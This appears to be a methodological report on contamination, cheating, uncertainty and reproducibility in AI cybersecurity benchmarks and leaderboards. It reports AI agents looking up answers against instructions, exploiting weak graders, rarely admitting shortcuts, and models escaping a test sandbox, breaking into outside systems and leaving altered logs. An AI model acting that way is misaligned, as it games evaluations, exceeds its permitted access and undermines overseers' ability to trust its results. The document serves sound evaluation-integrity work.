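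| Route | Example with the caption bug | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model saw the maintainers' fix in its training data | usually none |
| Lookup | The agent finds the bug report online | a web request in the log |
| Environment | The project's version history, left on the test machine, includes the fix | a command in the log |

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination more finely, into four kinds that come through training and one that happens during a run. An organiser can't rule out contamination during a run in advance, because it depends on what a particular model could access and what it did. Angulo et al. also argue that keeping a benchmark private prevents only one of the five kinds. For instance, a private task may still be based on a public bug report that the model has seen.

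Publishing a benchmark makes it easier for known answers to reach the agent by every route. Other people need the tasks and the grader to repeat a result, but once the files are online, they can end up in a training set or the agent can find them through a search. If the organiser keeps them private, readers have to take the scores on trust.

### Models trained after the AIxCC tasks became public

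FuzzingBrain published its evaluation framework. AIxCC had also promised to release its code and data as open source, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. When Sheng and colleagues introduced the leaderboard in September 2025, the eight models in their DEF CON test were already in use, so those models are unlikely to have trained on the published tasks. Any model with training data from after that month could have trained on them, and this probably includes most of the leading models of late 2026.

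The AIxCC organisers planted most of the competition's bugs, so those had no public fix beforehand, whereas the fix for a historical bug in CyberGym may have been online for years. But a model has probably seen the original code of a well-known project such as curl, and might notice what the organisers changed.

Automatic grading also makes the tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and learns from its scores. A model could learn an answer that way without reading the published fix.

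One way to look for an effect is to separate old vulnerabilities from new ones. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration testing benchmark, compares the publication date of each catalogued vulnerability with each model's knowledge cutoff. Depending on the model, 94 to 219 of the benchmark's 291 vulnerabilities were either new or not in the public catalogue. Of these, 83 were uncatalogued, so for one model only 11 catalogued vulnerabilities were new.

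If a model does much better on the old group, memory is a possible explanation, though the new bugs may be harder. The dates are also uncertain because developers report them themselves. FuzzingBrain's 36 challenges can't easily be split this way because they became public at about the same time.

A model that has seen an answer may not be able to use it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured the effect of seeing answers, using 2,048 new programming tasks with four possible answers each. The correct answer depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same task.

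Knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Since guessing gives 25%, even the largest gain left accuracy at only about 36%, although the training data contained each fact 64 times. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, so renaming functions in an old security task may not remove the advantage of having seen it in training. The figures depend on Singh's training settings and on tasks built to require memory, so leaderboards can't use them to correct scores.

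The security company Endor Labs has a patching benchmark that distinguishes this kind of recall from looking up a fix. The prompt tells the agent to rely only on its own reasoning, but an instruction can't remove a fix the model has memorized. Such recall may not matter to someone who only wants the bug repaired.

### Lookups in Tencent's CyberGym run

Tencent gave its agents internet access when it ran its system on CyberGym, but instructed them in the prompt not to search for known vulnerabilities. Language models later reviewed the tool calls in every successful run, and Tencent discarded and reran 127 attempts that had broken the rule. It also checked 50 of the cleared runs by hand and found no further violations. If those 50 were a random sample, the result is still compatible with violations in up to about 6% of the cleared runs, or about 75 tasks.

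Angulo and colleagues don't count prompt rules as a control, because the rules work only if the system under test obeys them. The evidence so far supports this view. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model checked in its cyber tests sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, and common shortcuts included searching for solutions online. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, because they described their shortcuts as wrong less than half the time.

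Successful lookups can still be rare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old logs for them. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that such lookups produced at least 0.3% of the results on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and only two of them, o3 and GPT-5, had found Cybench answers online. By comparison, Tencent's 127 lookups could account for up to 8.4% of its tasks.

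AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, but the rates differed between models. Leaving the internet open therefore favours models that are more willing to look up answers, or better at it, and readers would mistake their higher scores for skill at finding bugs.

### What to do with a run that broke the rules

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 on its own, fails 30 and looks up the answers to the other 20. When the organiser reruns those 20, the agent solves eight without a lookup.

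| Treatment of the 20 lookups | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
| Drop them | 62.5% |
| Discard and rerun them | 58% |
| Mark them as failures | 50% |

Rerunning keeps looked-up answers out of the score, but it can unfairly favor agents that look for them. An agent may look for the answer because it is stuck. The rerun then gives it a second attempt at a task it was about to fail, while an agent that fails without looking gets only one. If the 30 runs that failed without looking also had a second attempt and a quarter succeeded, the score would rise by another seven or eight points.

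Marking lookups as failures, by contrast, can understate an agent's ability, because an agent that searches online before trying anything else might have solved the task by itself. Rerunning every task with the network off would treat all attempts equally, but it would require a second evaluation.

Marking the 127 lookups as failures would have lowered Tencent's score by at most 8.4 points, from 84.0% to 75.6%. That would require the lookups to have come from 127 different tasks and every rerun to have succeeded. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, since some reruns must have failed or involved the same task. Even 75.6% is above the 68.7% that Zhipu AI reported for the same model in Claude Code.

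On other tests, the way cheating attempts are scored can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them would have removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

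CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding such runs when they are rare and failing them automatically when they are common. For a leaderboard, applying the same rule to every entry matters most. If one company repeats the runs in which its agent looked up the answer and another counts them as failures, the ranking partly reflects that difference in policy.

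### Answers left inside the test environment

An agent can also find an answer without going online. CAISI discovered that some agents had found a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. In SWE-bench Verified, the version history included changes made after the bug report. Claude Opus 4 viewed some of these changes, though CAISI never saw it open the fix for the bug it was working on.

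Feedback from the grader can also reveal part of the answer. In CyberGym, an agent can fairly test its input on the vulnerable program, since anyone looking for the bug would have that program. But if the agent also sees the grader's result for the fixed program, it can try one crash after another until it finds one that the fix prevents.

Part of Tencent's first run used feedback of this kind, and the run scored 85.1%. After a discussion with the CyberGym team, Tencent replaced the feedback with a check by its own system, which compared each crash with the bug description without using the fixed program. The score fell to 84.0%, a loss of about 17 tasks. Some of that drop could be chance. However, because only part of the first run used the feedback, its effect on those tasks may have been larger than the overall drop suggests.

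Removing known answers doesn't stop agents from exploiting a weak grader. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench requires agents to exploit a particular known vulnerability, but in at least 4.8% of the logs, the agent passed by crashing the server some other way. Those agents had not found an answer, so only a better grader would have stopped them.

### Stricter rules at Terminal-Bench and CyberBench

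On Terminal-Bench, an attempt scores zero if the model exploits a loophole, for example by finding the solution online. If the company submitting the model alters the benchmark or gives its agent information about particular tasks, the organisers take down the whole entry.

The organisers introduced these rules after several incidents. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and later apologised publicly. QuantFlow had uploaded the benchmark's tests along with its agent, and said this was an accident. ForgeCode's agent wrote itself a file of instructions at the start of each task, and in several cases the file included a solution from the internet. Terminal-Bench removed the first two entries and scored the affected ForgeCode attempts as zero.

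Companies must now submit a full log of every successful attempt, and a language model checks the logs for loopholes. The organisers plan to publish this checker so that companies can use it before submitting. Checking only successful attempts makes sense because only they can inflate a score, but it can't show how often an agent looked for an answer and failed.

Vals AI went further and reran CyberBench. Version 1.1 runs the agents in sandboxes without internet access, uses a stricter grader, and introduces the selection of 56 patch tasks. Vals AI warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. A model might score lower in the new version because it could no longer look up answers, because the old grader had accepted bad patches, or because of the choice of tasks. Running a few models offline with the old grader would separate the effect of removing internet access from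 that of the stricter grader.

The bugs in CyberBench date from after the period CyberGym covers, but a model released in late 2026 may still have trained on their fixes.

### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No network | lookup | no documentation or extra tools |
| History and answer files removed | environment | no clues from earlier changes |
| Grader the agent can't read | environment | harder to debug the program |
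| Tasks newer than the model | training | fewer usable tasks with each new model |
| Gated download | training and lookup, in part | delays, and reliance on users' promises |
| Private tasks | training and lookup of the tasks themselves | outsiders can't check the scores |
| Live stream of new bugs | training | different tasks at different times |

FuzzingBrain-Bench combines the first three. Sheng and colleagues block the agent's network access and remove the version history, the bug report and the reference PoC from each challenge. They also keep the grading settings and compiled harness out of the agent's reach. The challenge names, such as avro-03, contain no information about the faulty function.

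These measures cover answers the agent could look up or find in its environment, but not answers the model may have seen in training. Every challenge comes from a published bug report, so a model may remember the bug even though the agent has no access to the report.

Cutting off the network also blocks legitimate work. In CAISI's cyber tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI therefore lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites, though it runs its coding tests offline. Similarly, removing only the later part of a project's history would leave the agent the earlier changes, which a developer would normally have.

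Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cyber test with relaxed safeguards escaped their sandbox and broke into other companies' systems. Investigators disagree about whether this gave the models access to the answers, but they found that the logs had been altered. Angulo and colleagues conclude that organisers can't use a log to prove that isolation held if the agent could have changed that log, so they need to monitor the sandbox boundary separately.

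OpenSSF requires users to share their contact details and agree not to train models on the CRSBench dataset before they can download it. The files include canary strings, unusual pieces of text that developers can search for to keep the files out of training data. If a model can reproduce one, its training data probably contained the files. The known vulnerabilities and patches are in a separate download, so an evaluator can leave them off the machine where the agent runs.

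Some tasks were public before these restrictions were introduced. OSS-CRS (2026), a conference presentation, lists AIxCC challenges among the dataset's sources, and anyone can get those elsewhere without agreeing to any terms. A canary added to the dataset's files won't show whether a model trained on the earlier copies.

BB Arena keeps its 100 targets private and says that models can't have trained on them. To get credit for a step, the agent must produce proof specific to its own copy of the target, so an answer taken from another copy wouldn't work. Because the targets are private, outsiders can't inspect them for faults or repeat the test. BB Arena also offers practice targets for AI training. A developer that used these could gain an advantage if they resemble the 100 in the benchmark, even if none is identical.

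*Live Kernel Crash Resolution*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, continually adds newly reported Linux kernel crashes, which an agent has to reproduce and repair. A model can't have trained on a crash reported after its training ended, but the maintainers might publish a fix while the agent is working, so the organiser still has to stop the agent from looking it up. Adding new crashes also makes models harder to compare. If the crashes in June are harder than those in January, a model tested in June will look worse unless the models tested earlier are also run on the June crashes.

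### What counts as proof

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. For each configuration, they checked whether answers could have reached the agent through training, lookups or the evaluation setup. They counted a route as closed only if they had complete evidence, and none of the 27 routes (three per configuration) met that standard.

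They confirmed incidents in four of the nine configurations, all involving answers or other task material that had got into the prompts, examples, scaffold or grader inputs. Three of these incidents were still present in the current version. They could not establish that any agent in these configurations had looked up an answer, although missing logs left several cases unresolved. The judgments were also difficult, and before discussing them, the two researchers who assessed the evidence agreed on whether an incident had occurred in only four of the nine cases.

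The same study then tested whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. It paired each benchmark task with a similar bug fix from the same project but outside the benchmark. Without tools, the models read each bug description and named up to three files that the fix might have changed. Many descriptions revealed a file name, and removing those pairs and one other left 100 of the original 199 pairs.

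| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 points (−3 to +23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 points (−7 to +21) |

Both models did better on the benchmark tasks, which is consistent with memorisation, but the intervals for the differences include zero. If the difference for GPT-4.1 stayed the same size, about 170 pairs would have been enough to exclude zero. The matched fixes were also public, so the models may have memorised some of them too, which would hide part of the effect. In a second test, the models had to recall lines from the fixes, but the automatic scorer detected only one of the five answers in which people saw real recall. The study therefore does not establish whether memorisation raised any scores.

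The four incidents and the inconclusive test don't contradict each other, because different kinds of evidence support different claims.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The answer was public before the model's training data ended | The model could have seen it |
| The agent had open internet access | The agent could have looked it up |
| The log shows the agent opening the answer | The agent had the answer in that run |
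| The model reproduces a canary string | Its training data probably included the files |
| The model does better on published tasks than on equally hard new ones | Exposure probably raised the score |
| The same model does better after training on the answers | Exposure raised the score |

The first two kinds of evidence only show that contamination was possible. Even if a log shows that the agent opened the answer, the agent might have succeeded without it. The last kind is the strongest, but only someone who can train the model can produce it.

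Most evaluators publish too little for readers to judge whether known answers were kept from the model. Angulo and colleagues had two people check 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for information on five kinds of contamination, and none covered all five. In 21 of them, the model had some way to obtain answers during the run, and only one fully described how the evaluators had controlled this. The two checkers often disagreed about this category, so the figures are rough.

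FuzzingBrain could test its leaderboard by planting new bugs in the same projects and keeping them private until the test was over. Suppose a model trained before September 2025 solves 20 of the 36 published challenges and 18 of 36 new ones, while a later model solves 30 and 24. The older model's drop of two would suggest the new set is slightly harder. The later model's drop is six, so exposure to the published challenges may account for about four of its successes. Each set would need more than 36 challenges to rule out chance. The organisers could then publish the new bugs so others could check the result, and plant different ones for the next round.

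## Repeated runs, uncertainty and reproduction by others

A model that solves 20 of FuzzingBrain's 36 challenges in one run might solve 18 or 23 in the next with the same scaffold, limits and grader. If another laboratory then runs the published code and the model solves 14, the cause could be chance, a different machine or an undocumented setting.

| Check | What stays the same | What it can expose |
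|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | team, code, machines, model | how much the score varies by chance |
| Rerun the published code elsewhere | code, tasks, model | missing files, unrecorded settings, dependence on one machine or account |
| Rebuild the benchmark independently | the task definition and usually the bugs | mistakes in the original code, choices that the description left out |

An independent rebuild of the evaluation can expose a faulty grader, which repeated runs can't do because the fault recurs in each one. If the rebuild and the original give different scores, someone still has to work out which version is wrong.

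### What changes between runs

A language model picks each piece of text at random from the likely continuations. If it opens a different file on its third turn, the rest of the run can go differently.

The model itself may also have changed between runs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts, and found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice and kept the same name. They also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, could by default serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under one name. Using a dated model name helps, but doesn't guarantee that two runs used the same model.

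An update to OpenAI's interface removed an option from o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently. An organiser who missed such a failure would have recorded low scores for those two models only.

Rate limits and busy machines use up part of a time limit, and hardware can affect scores in other ways. A new compiler or library version can change whether an input crashes the program. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes an update to their benchmark of attacks on web applications. The update locks package versions so that later builds match earlier ones. Some crashes are unreliable even when the software stays the same, so FuzzingBrain-Bench runs each input three times.

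Three runs on the same afternoon show the effect of sampling and unreliable crashes, but not of a model update the following month. Runs spread over several weeks include both kinds of variation, but the organiser needs several runs on each date to tell them apart.

### Margins of error

If a model solves a share p of N tasks, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

The margin is widest at a success rate of 50%:

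| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain Leaderboard | 36 | 16 points |
| CRSBench, end-to-end test | 51 | 14 points |
| CyberBench | 116 | 9 points |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 2.5 points |

A model that solves 20 of 36 challenges scores 56%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 39% to 72%. Smaller tests have more uncertainty. *CVE-Bench*, a test on 20 Python vulnerabilities that shares its name with the web benchmark, has a margin of error of 22 points. On CyberBench, the margin of error for a score near 80% is about seven points, but only 2.5 points separate the top three entries in the table that Vals AI published on 5 November 2026.

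These margins apply to a claim about similar bugs in general. Someone who cares only about these particular 36 challenges needs a narrower margin, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. With k runs per task, the variance of the average score is

(V(tasks) + V(runs) / k) / N

where V(tasks) comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and V(runs) from chance within each task. For the narrower claim, V(tasks) drops out. The table below gives the margins for 36 tasks at a 50% success rate if the two sources contribute equally.

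| Runs per task | Margin for these 36 tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 3 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 12 points |

Ten runs per task cost ten times as much as one and still leave a 12-point margin of error for similar tasks. The organiser needs more bugs to narrow it much further.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose model A solves 20 of the 36 challenges and model B solves 15. Both models solve 10 of the same challenges, only A solves another 10, only B solves another 5, and neither solves the remaining 11. The challenges with the same result for both models don't help determine which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 15.

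If the models were equally good, each of those 15 tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (C(15,0) + C(15,1) + … + C(15,5)) / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 4,944 / 32,768 ≈ 0.30

A five-task lead like this would therefore arise by chance about 30% of the time. Even if B had solved none of the tasks A missed, a split of 5 to 0 would give p = 0.06. Under this test, a lead of fewer than six tasks cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, however many tasks the benchmark has.

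Four models patched all 19 bugs in FuzzingBrain's DEF CON test, so every bug that another model missed counts in their favour. They patched four more bugs than o4-mini (p = 0.13) and eight more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that the four models patch better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that they patch better than o4-mini.

On FuzzingBrain-Bench, Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the 77 challenges and Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50. The published totals imply that Opus alone crashed 12 to 14 of them and Sonnet alone crashed two to four. The p-value for the difference is between 0.01 and 0.03, so Opus's lead is probably real, even though each model ran only once.

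All these calculations treat the tasks as independent, but several tasks often come from one project. A model that understands ImageMagick's file formats has an advantage on every ImageMagick bug. If each project supplies m tasks and results within a project have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 36 challenges came from nine projects with four each, and ρ were 0.3, the variance would nearly double and the margin would grow from 16 points to 22. CyberGym averages eight tasks per project, so the same correlation would raise its margin from 2.5 points to at least 4.4. A practical way to allow for this correlation is to recalculate the score many times on random selections of whole projects and measure how much it varies.

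The more entries a table has, the more pairs will appear to differ by chance. CyberBench's 48 entries form 1,128 pairs. If all 48 entries were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still find a difference in about 56 pairs. The entry in first place is also more likely than most to have had a lucky run, so its score will tend to fall when someone repeats the run.

A paired test needs both models' results on the same tasks. A Stanford page lists the BountyBench results of Zhang and colleagues for ten models and 24 items, but only 28% of the model-item pairs have a result. If the gaps were random, any two models would both have results for only about two items, far too few to compare them.

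### One attempt or several

Evaluators call the success rate of a single attempt pass@1. The any-of-k rate is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

That formula works for one task but not for a benchmark's average. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task in half the benchmark and no chance on the rest, its average is also 30%, but three attempts per task raise it only to 47%.

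In OpenSSF's bug-finding test, Claude Code succeeded in 62.9% of individual trials and found 80.3% of the vulnerabilities at least once in three trials. If its chance of success had been 62.9% on every vulnerability, three trials would have found 95% of them, so some vulnerabilities must have been much harder for it than others. Ordinary fuzzers gained far less from repetition. They succeeded in 24.6% of trials and found 26.3% of the vulnerabilities at least once. With eight hours per trial, a fuzzer nearly always either found a given bug every time or never found it.

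Allowing more attempts per task can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves the same half of the tasks, and model B has a 30% chance on every task. A leads 50% to 30% on one attempt, but B leads 66% to 50% when a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

Reaching the higher figure also costs more, about $51 per vulnerability for three Claude Code trials. The extra cost may be worthwhile for PoVs, but a wrong patch can pass the available tests, so for patches pass@1 is usually closer to what the user gets.

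CyberGym counts a task as solved if any trial succeeds, so an entry with ten trials has an advantage over one with a single trial. To put entries on an equal footing, an organiser with n attempts per task, of which c succeeded, can calculate the chance that k of them chosen at random include a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With two successes in five attempts, the any-of-three rate for that task is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

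A model's worst results matter to users who need it to work every time. In the trade-data test that Zhang and colleagues used to study scaffolds and scorers, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models on average but scored 0 in its worst case. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1. A security team could likewise count the bugs that a model patches successfully in all three of its attempts.

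### The Inspect version of CyberGym

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, includes its own version of CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues. In May 2026, GPT-4.1 scored 11.6% on all 1,507 standard tasks in this version, compared with 9.4% in the original paper, a difference of about 33 tasks.

If the two runs had used separate sets of tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores would be about 2.2 points, almost exactly the gap observed. Both runs used the same tasks, which normally makes the margin smaller, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

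The setups differ in several ways. The paper's figure comes from OpenHands, while the Inspect version runs the model in its own agent loop. Inspect's developers set a limit of 202 messages to match the paper's 100 iterations, presumably allowing two messages per iteration and two to start the conversation. They also let the agent see longer command output on some tasks. The agent has no internet access, so it can't install software, although the test machine includes some security tools.

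Longer output would tend to help the model, and the lack of internet access would tend to hurt it. Finding out which difference mattered would require changing one at a time. The agreement is close enough for most purposes, since GPT-4.1 fails about nine tasks in ten in both versions. But another model that scored 11% in OpenHands would beat GPT-4.1's original score and fall below its Inspect score, so a ranking shouldn't mix the two.

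A bigger problem was that the Inspect version's grader sometimes tested the wrong PoC. The developers fixed this on 3 April 2026 and declared all earlier results invalid. A rebuild can introduce new errors, and here readers can use the version number (now 2-A) to identify which results to discard.

### Competition systems outside the competition

All seven AIxCC finalists released their code. When Chin and colleagues examined it more than half a year later, they found the systems largely unusable outside the original teams. Each team had built its own tools for managing machines, budgets and patch testing, and the released code still depended on the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage.

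FuzzingBrain, Buttercup and RoboDuck later gained standalone versions, and a fourth team, Artiphishell, published a guide to running its system locally. Chin and colleagues found neither a standalone version nor a local guide for the other three. A standalone version makes it much easier for outsiders to rerun a leaderboard, but they also need the tasks, the stored analysis and the settings for each entry.

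Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules to their own framework. The work took about three person-days for one module, more than four for another and one for the third. They kept the main methods but left out several secondary parts, including one that had contributed 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the competition. On one 32-core machine, with a limit of $50 and 24 hours per project, the modules found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

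The new bugs show that the methods work outside the competition. They don't reproduce Atlantis's competition score, because the tasks, budget and machines were different and the patching agents were missing. A closer test would be to run the ported modules on the final's challenges and compare the vulnerabilities they find with the original list.

The framework also lets a system request a model by a general name such as "claude-sonnet", which the operator links to a particular version. The operator can then change models with one edit to a settings file. But two laboratories running identical code with the same general name can be using different models, so each has to record the version it used.

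### When to rerun a failed run

In its CyberGym evaluation, Tencent reran 162 attempts after infrastructure failures, including timeouts and errors from the model's provider, lost network connections and coding agent crashes. Ordinary failures to find or trigger a bug stayed in the results. If all 162 reruns had succeeded on different tasks, counting the original attempts as failures would have lowered the score from 84.0% to 73.2%.

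Rerunning a task is fair when the failure had nothing to do with the agent's work. If a model would solve 60% of the tasks and an outage destroys a random tenth of its runs, counting the lost runs as failures lowers its expected score to 54%. Rerunning them brings the expected score back to 60%.

The organiser must choose which runs to repeat without looking at whether the agent succeeded. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and a short outage affects ten of its 100 runs, six of which recover and succeed. If the organiser reruns only the four that failed, the expected score rises to 62.4%, because the agent gets a second chance only at runs it failed. This bias is probably small in Tencent's results, because its system retries automatically after short outages, and a run that needed a rerun had probably lost its connection for too long to succeed.

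Crashes of the coding agent are harder to judge. A crash should count as a failure if it resulted from the agent's work, for example if the agent filled the machine's memory with its own test program, but not if the logging software crashed. A buyer choosing between systems may still want to count every crash, since they would lose time whatever the cause.

A leaderboard can avoid most disputes by writing its rule before the runs begin and publishing the number of reruns and their causes. OpenSSF's bug-finding results list 921 trials for 304 vulnerabilities, nine more than if each had been tried three times. The extra trials change the success rate by less than a percentage point, but with a note on reruns, readers would know where they came from.

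### Logs and error bars

Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They used language models to search the logs of four benchmarks for odd behaviour, and found that one scaffold for a customer-service test had leaked data to the agents. They discovered this after paying for the runs, and dropped that scaffold from the analysis. The average score alone would not have revealed the leak. One risk of publishing logs is that they may include working answers that later models could train on.

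Some error bars on their leaderboard's *Cybench* page also give little information about uncertainty. In a version whose newest model dates from February 2025, seven of the nine entries come from a single run and have no error bar. The other two have two runs each, and their bars extend from the lower score to the higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the 40 tasks both times, so its bar has zero length, although the two runs may have solved different sets of seven tasks. With seven of 40 tasks solved, the 95% margin of error for the success rate on similar tasks is about 12 percentage points.

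The page lets readers download the logs and enter new token prices to update the costs. With results for each task, they could also replace the error bars with paired tests.

### New versions, withdrawn models and old boards

Collinear AI launched CWE-bench, a security test for coding agents, in September 2026. The company keeps the test's 100 tasks private, and the best agent solved 47% at the first attempt. In one task, three of four leading agents repaired the publicly known flaws in how a program cancels access tokens but missed a new variant, and got no credit. Gonzalez (2026) announced a second version in *CWE-bench v2* on 3 November, with the stated aims of more coverage, quality and transparency.

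A change in score may come from the test instead of the model, as with CyberBench's new version. Running a few of the same models on both versions would show how much of the change the test caused. Comparing results on the tasks that both versions share would also help.

Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun it on new tasks or with a longer time limit. If the organiser has saved the PoVs and patches the model submitted, a new grader can still check them. The leaderboard entry is still evidence of what the model did at the time, so the organiser can keep it with a date and a note that nobody can repeat the run.

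The organiser can use a model with downloadable weights as a fixed reference by saving a copy and running it again with each update. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the setup has changed. The reference model has to solve some tasks and fail others. Llama 3.1 405B, the only downloadable model in that version of the *Cybench* table, solved none, so its score would reveal a change that made the test easier but not one that made it harder.

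A leaderboard can go out of date even if it keeps adding models. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it because of flawed tests and contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

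By then, the top score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to lenient tests and others to memorised answers. OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it considered broken, so nobody else can exclude them and recalculate the old scores.

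### The minimum record

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the organisers did about leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This trail covers the benchmark, but each entry also needs its own record, because a single missing setting can make an entry impossible to interpret. On CyberGym, for example, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with its "thinking" mode off and 22.0% with it on.

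An entry for an imaginary model on the FuzzingBrain Leaderboard might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | exact dated name, provider, reasoning setting and access level; runs on 1–3 December 2026 |
| Refusals and substitutions | 3 refusals, no answers from another model |
| Scaffold | code version, prompts and tools; no internet access |
| Tasks and supplied inputs | task set 1.2, all 36 challenges; correct fuzzer and stored analysis supplied |
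| Limits and machine | one hour, five tries per strategy, 16 cores, 64 GB; 9 of 108 runs reached the time limit |
| Grader | version 1.1; PoVs used to test each patch; known faulty tasks |
| Single attempts | 58 PoVs and 43 patches in 108 runs |
| Any of three attempts | 24 PoVs and 19 patches in 36 challenges |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for each rate, from resampling whole projects |
| Reruns | 2, both after provider outages, both from the start |
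| Cost | $200 at prices on the day; 61 million input and 1.1 million output tokens |
| Files | result of every run, submitted PoVs and patches, full logs |

The scaffold can fill in most of these fields automatically. An organiser who has time for only a few should start with the exact model name, the settings and the result of every run. Readers can use the results to calculate success rates and margins of error and to compare two models on the same tasks, but nobody can recover an unrecorded model version later.
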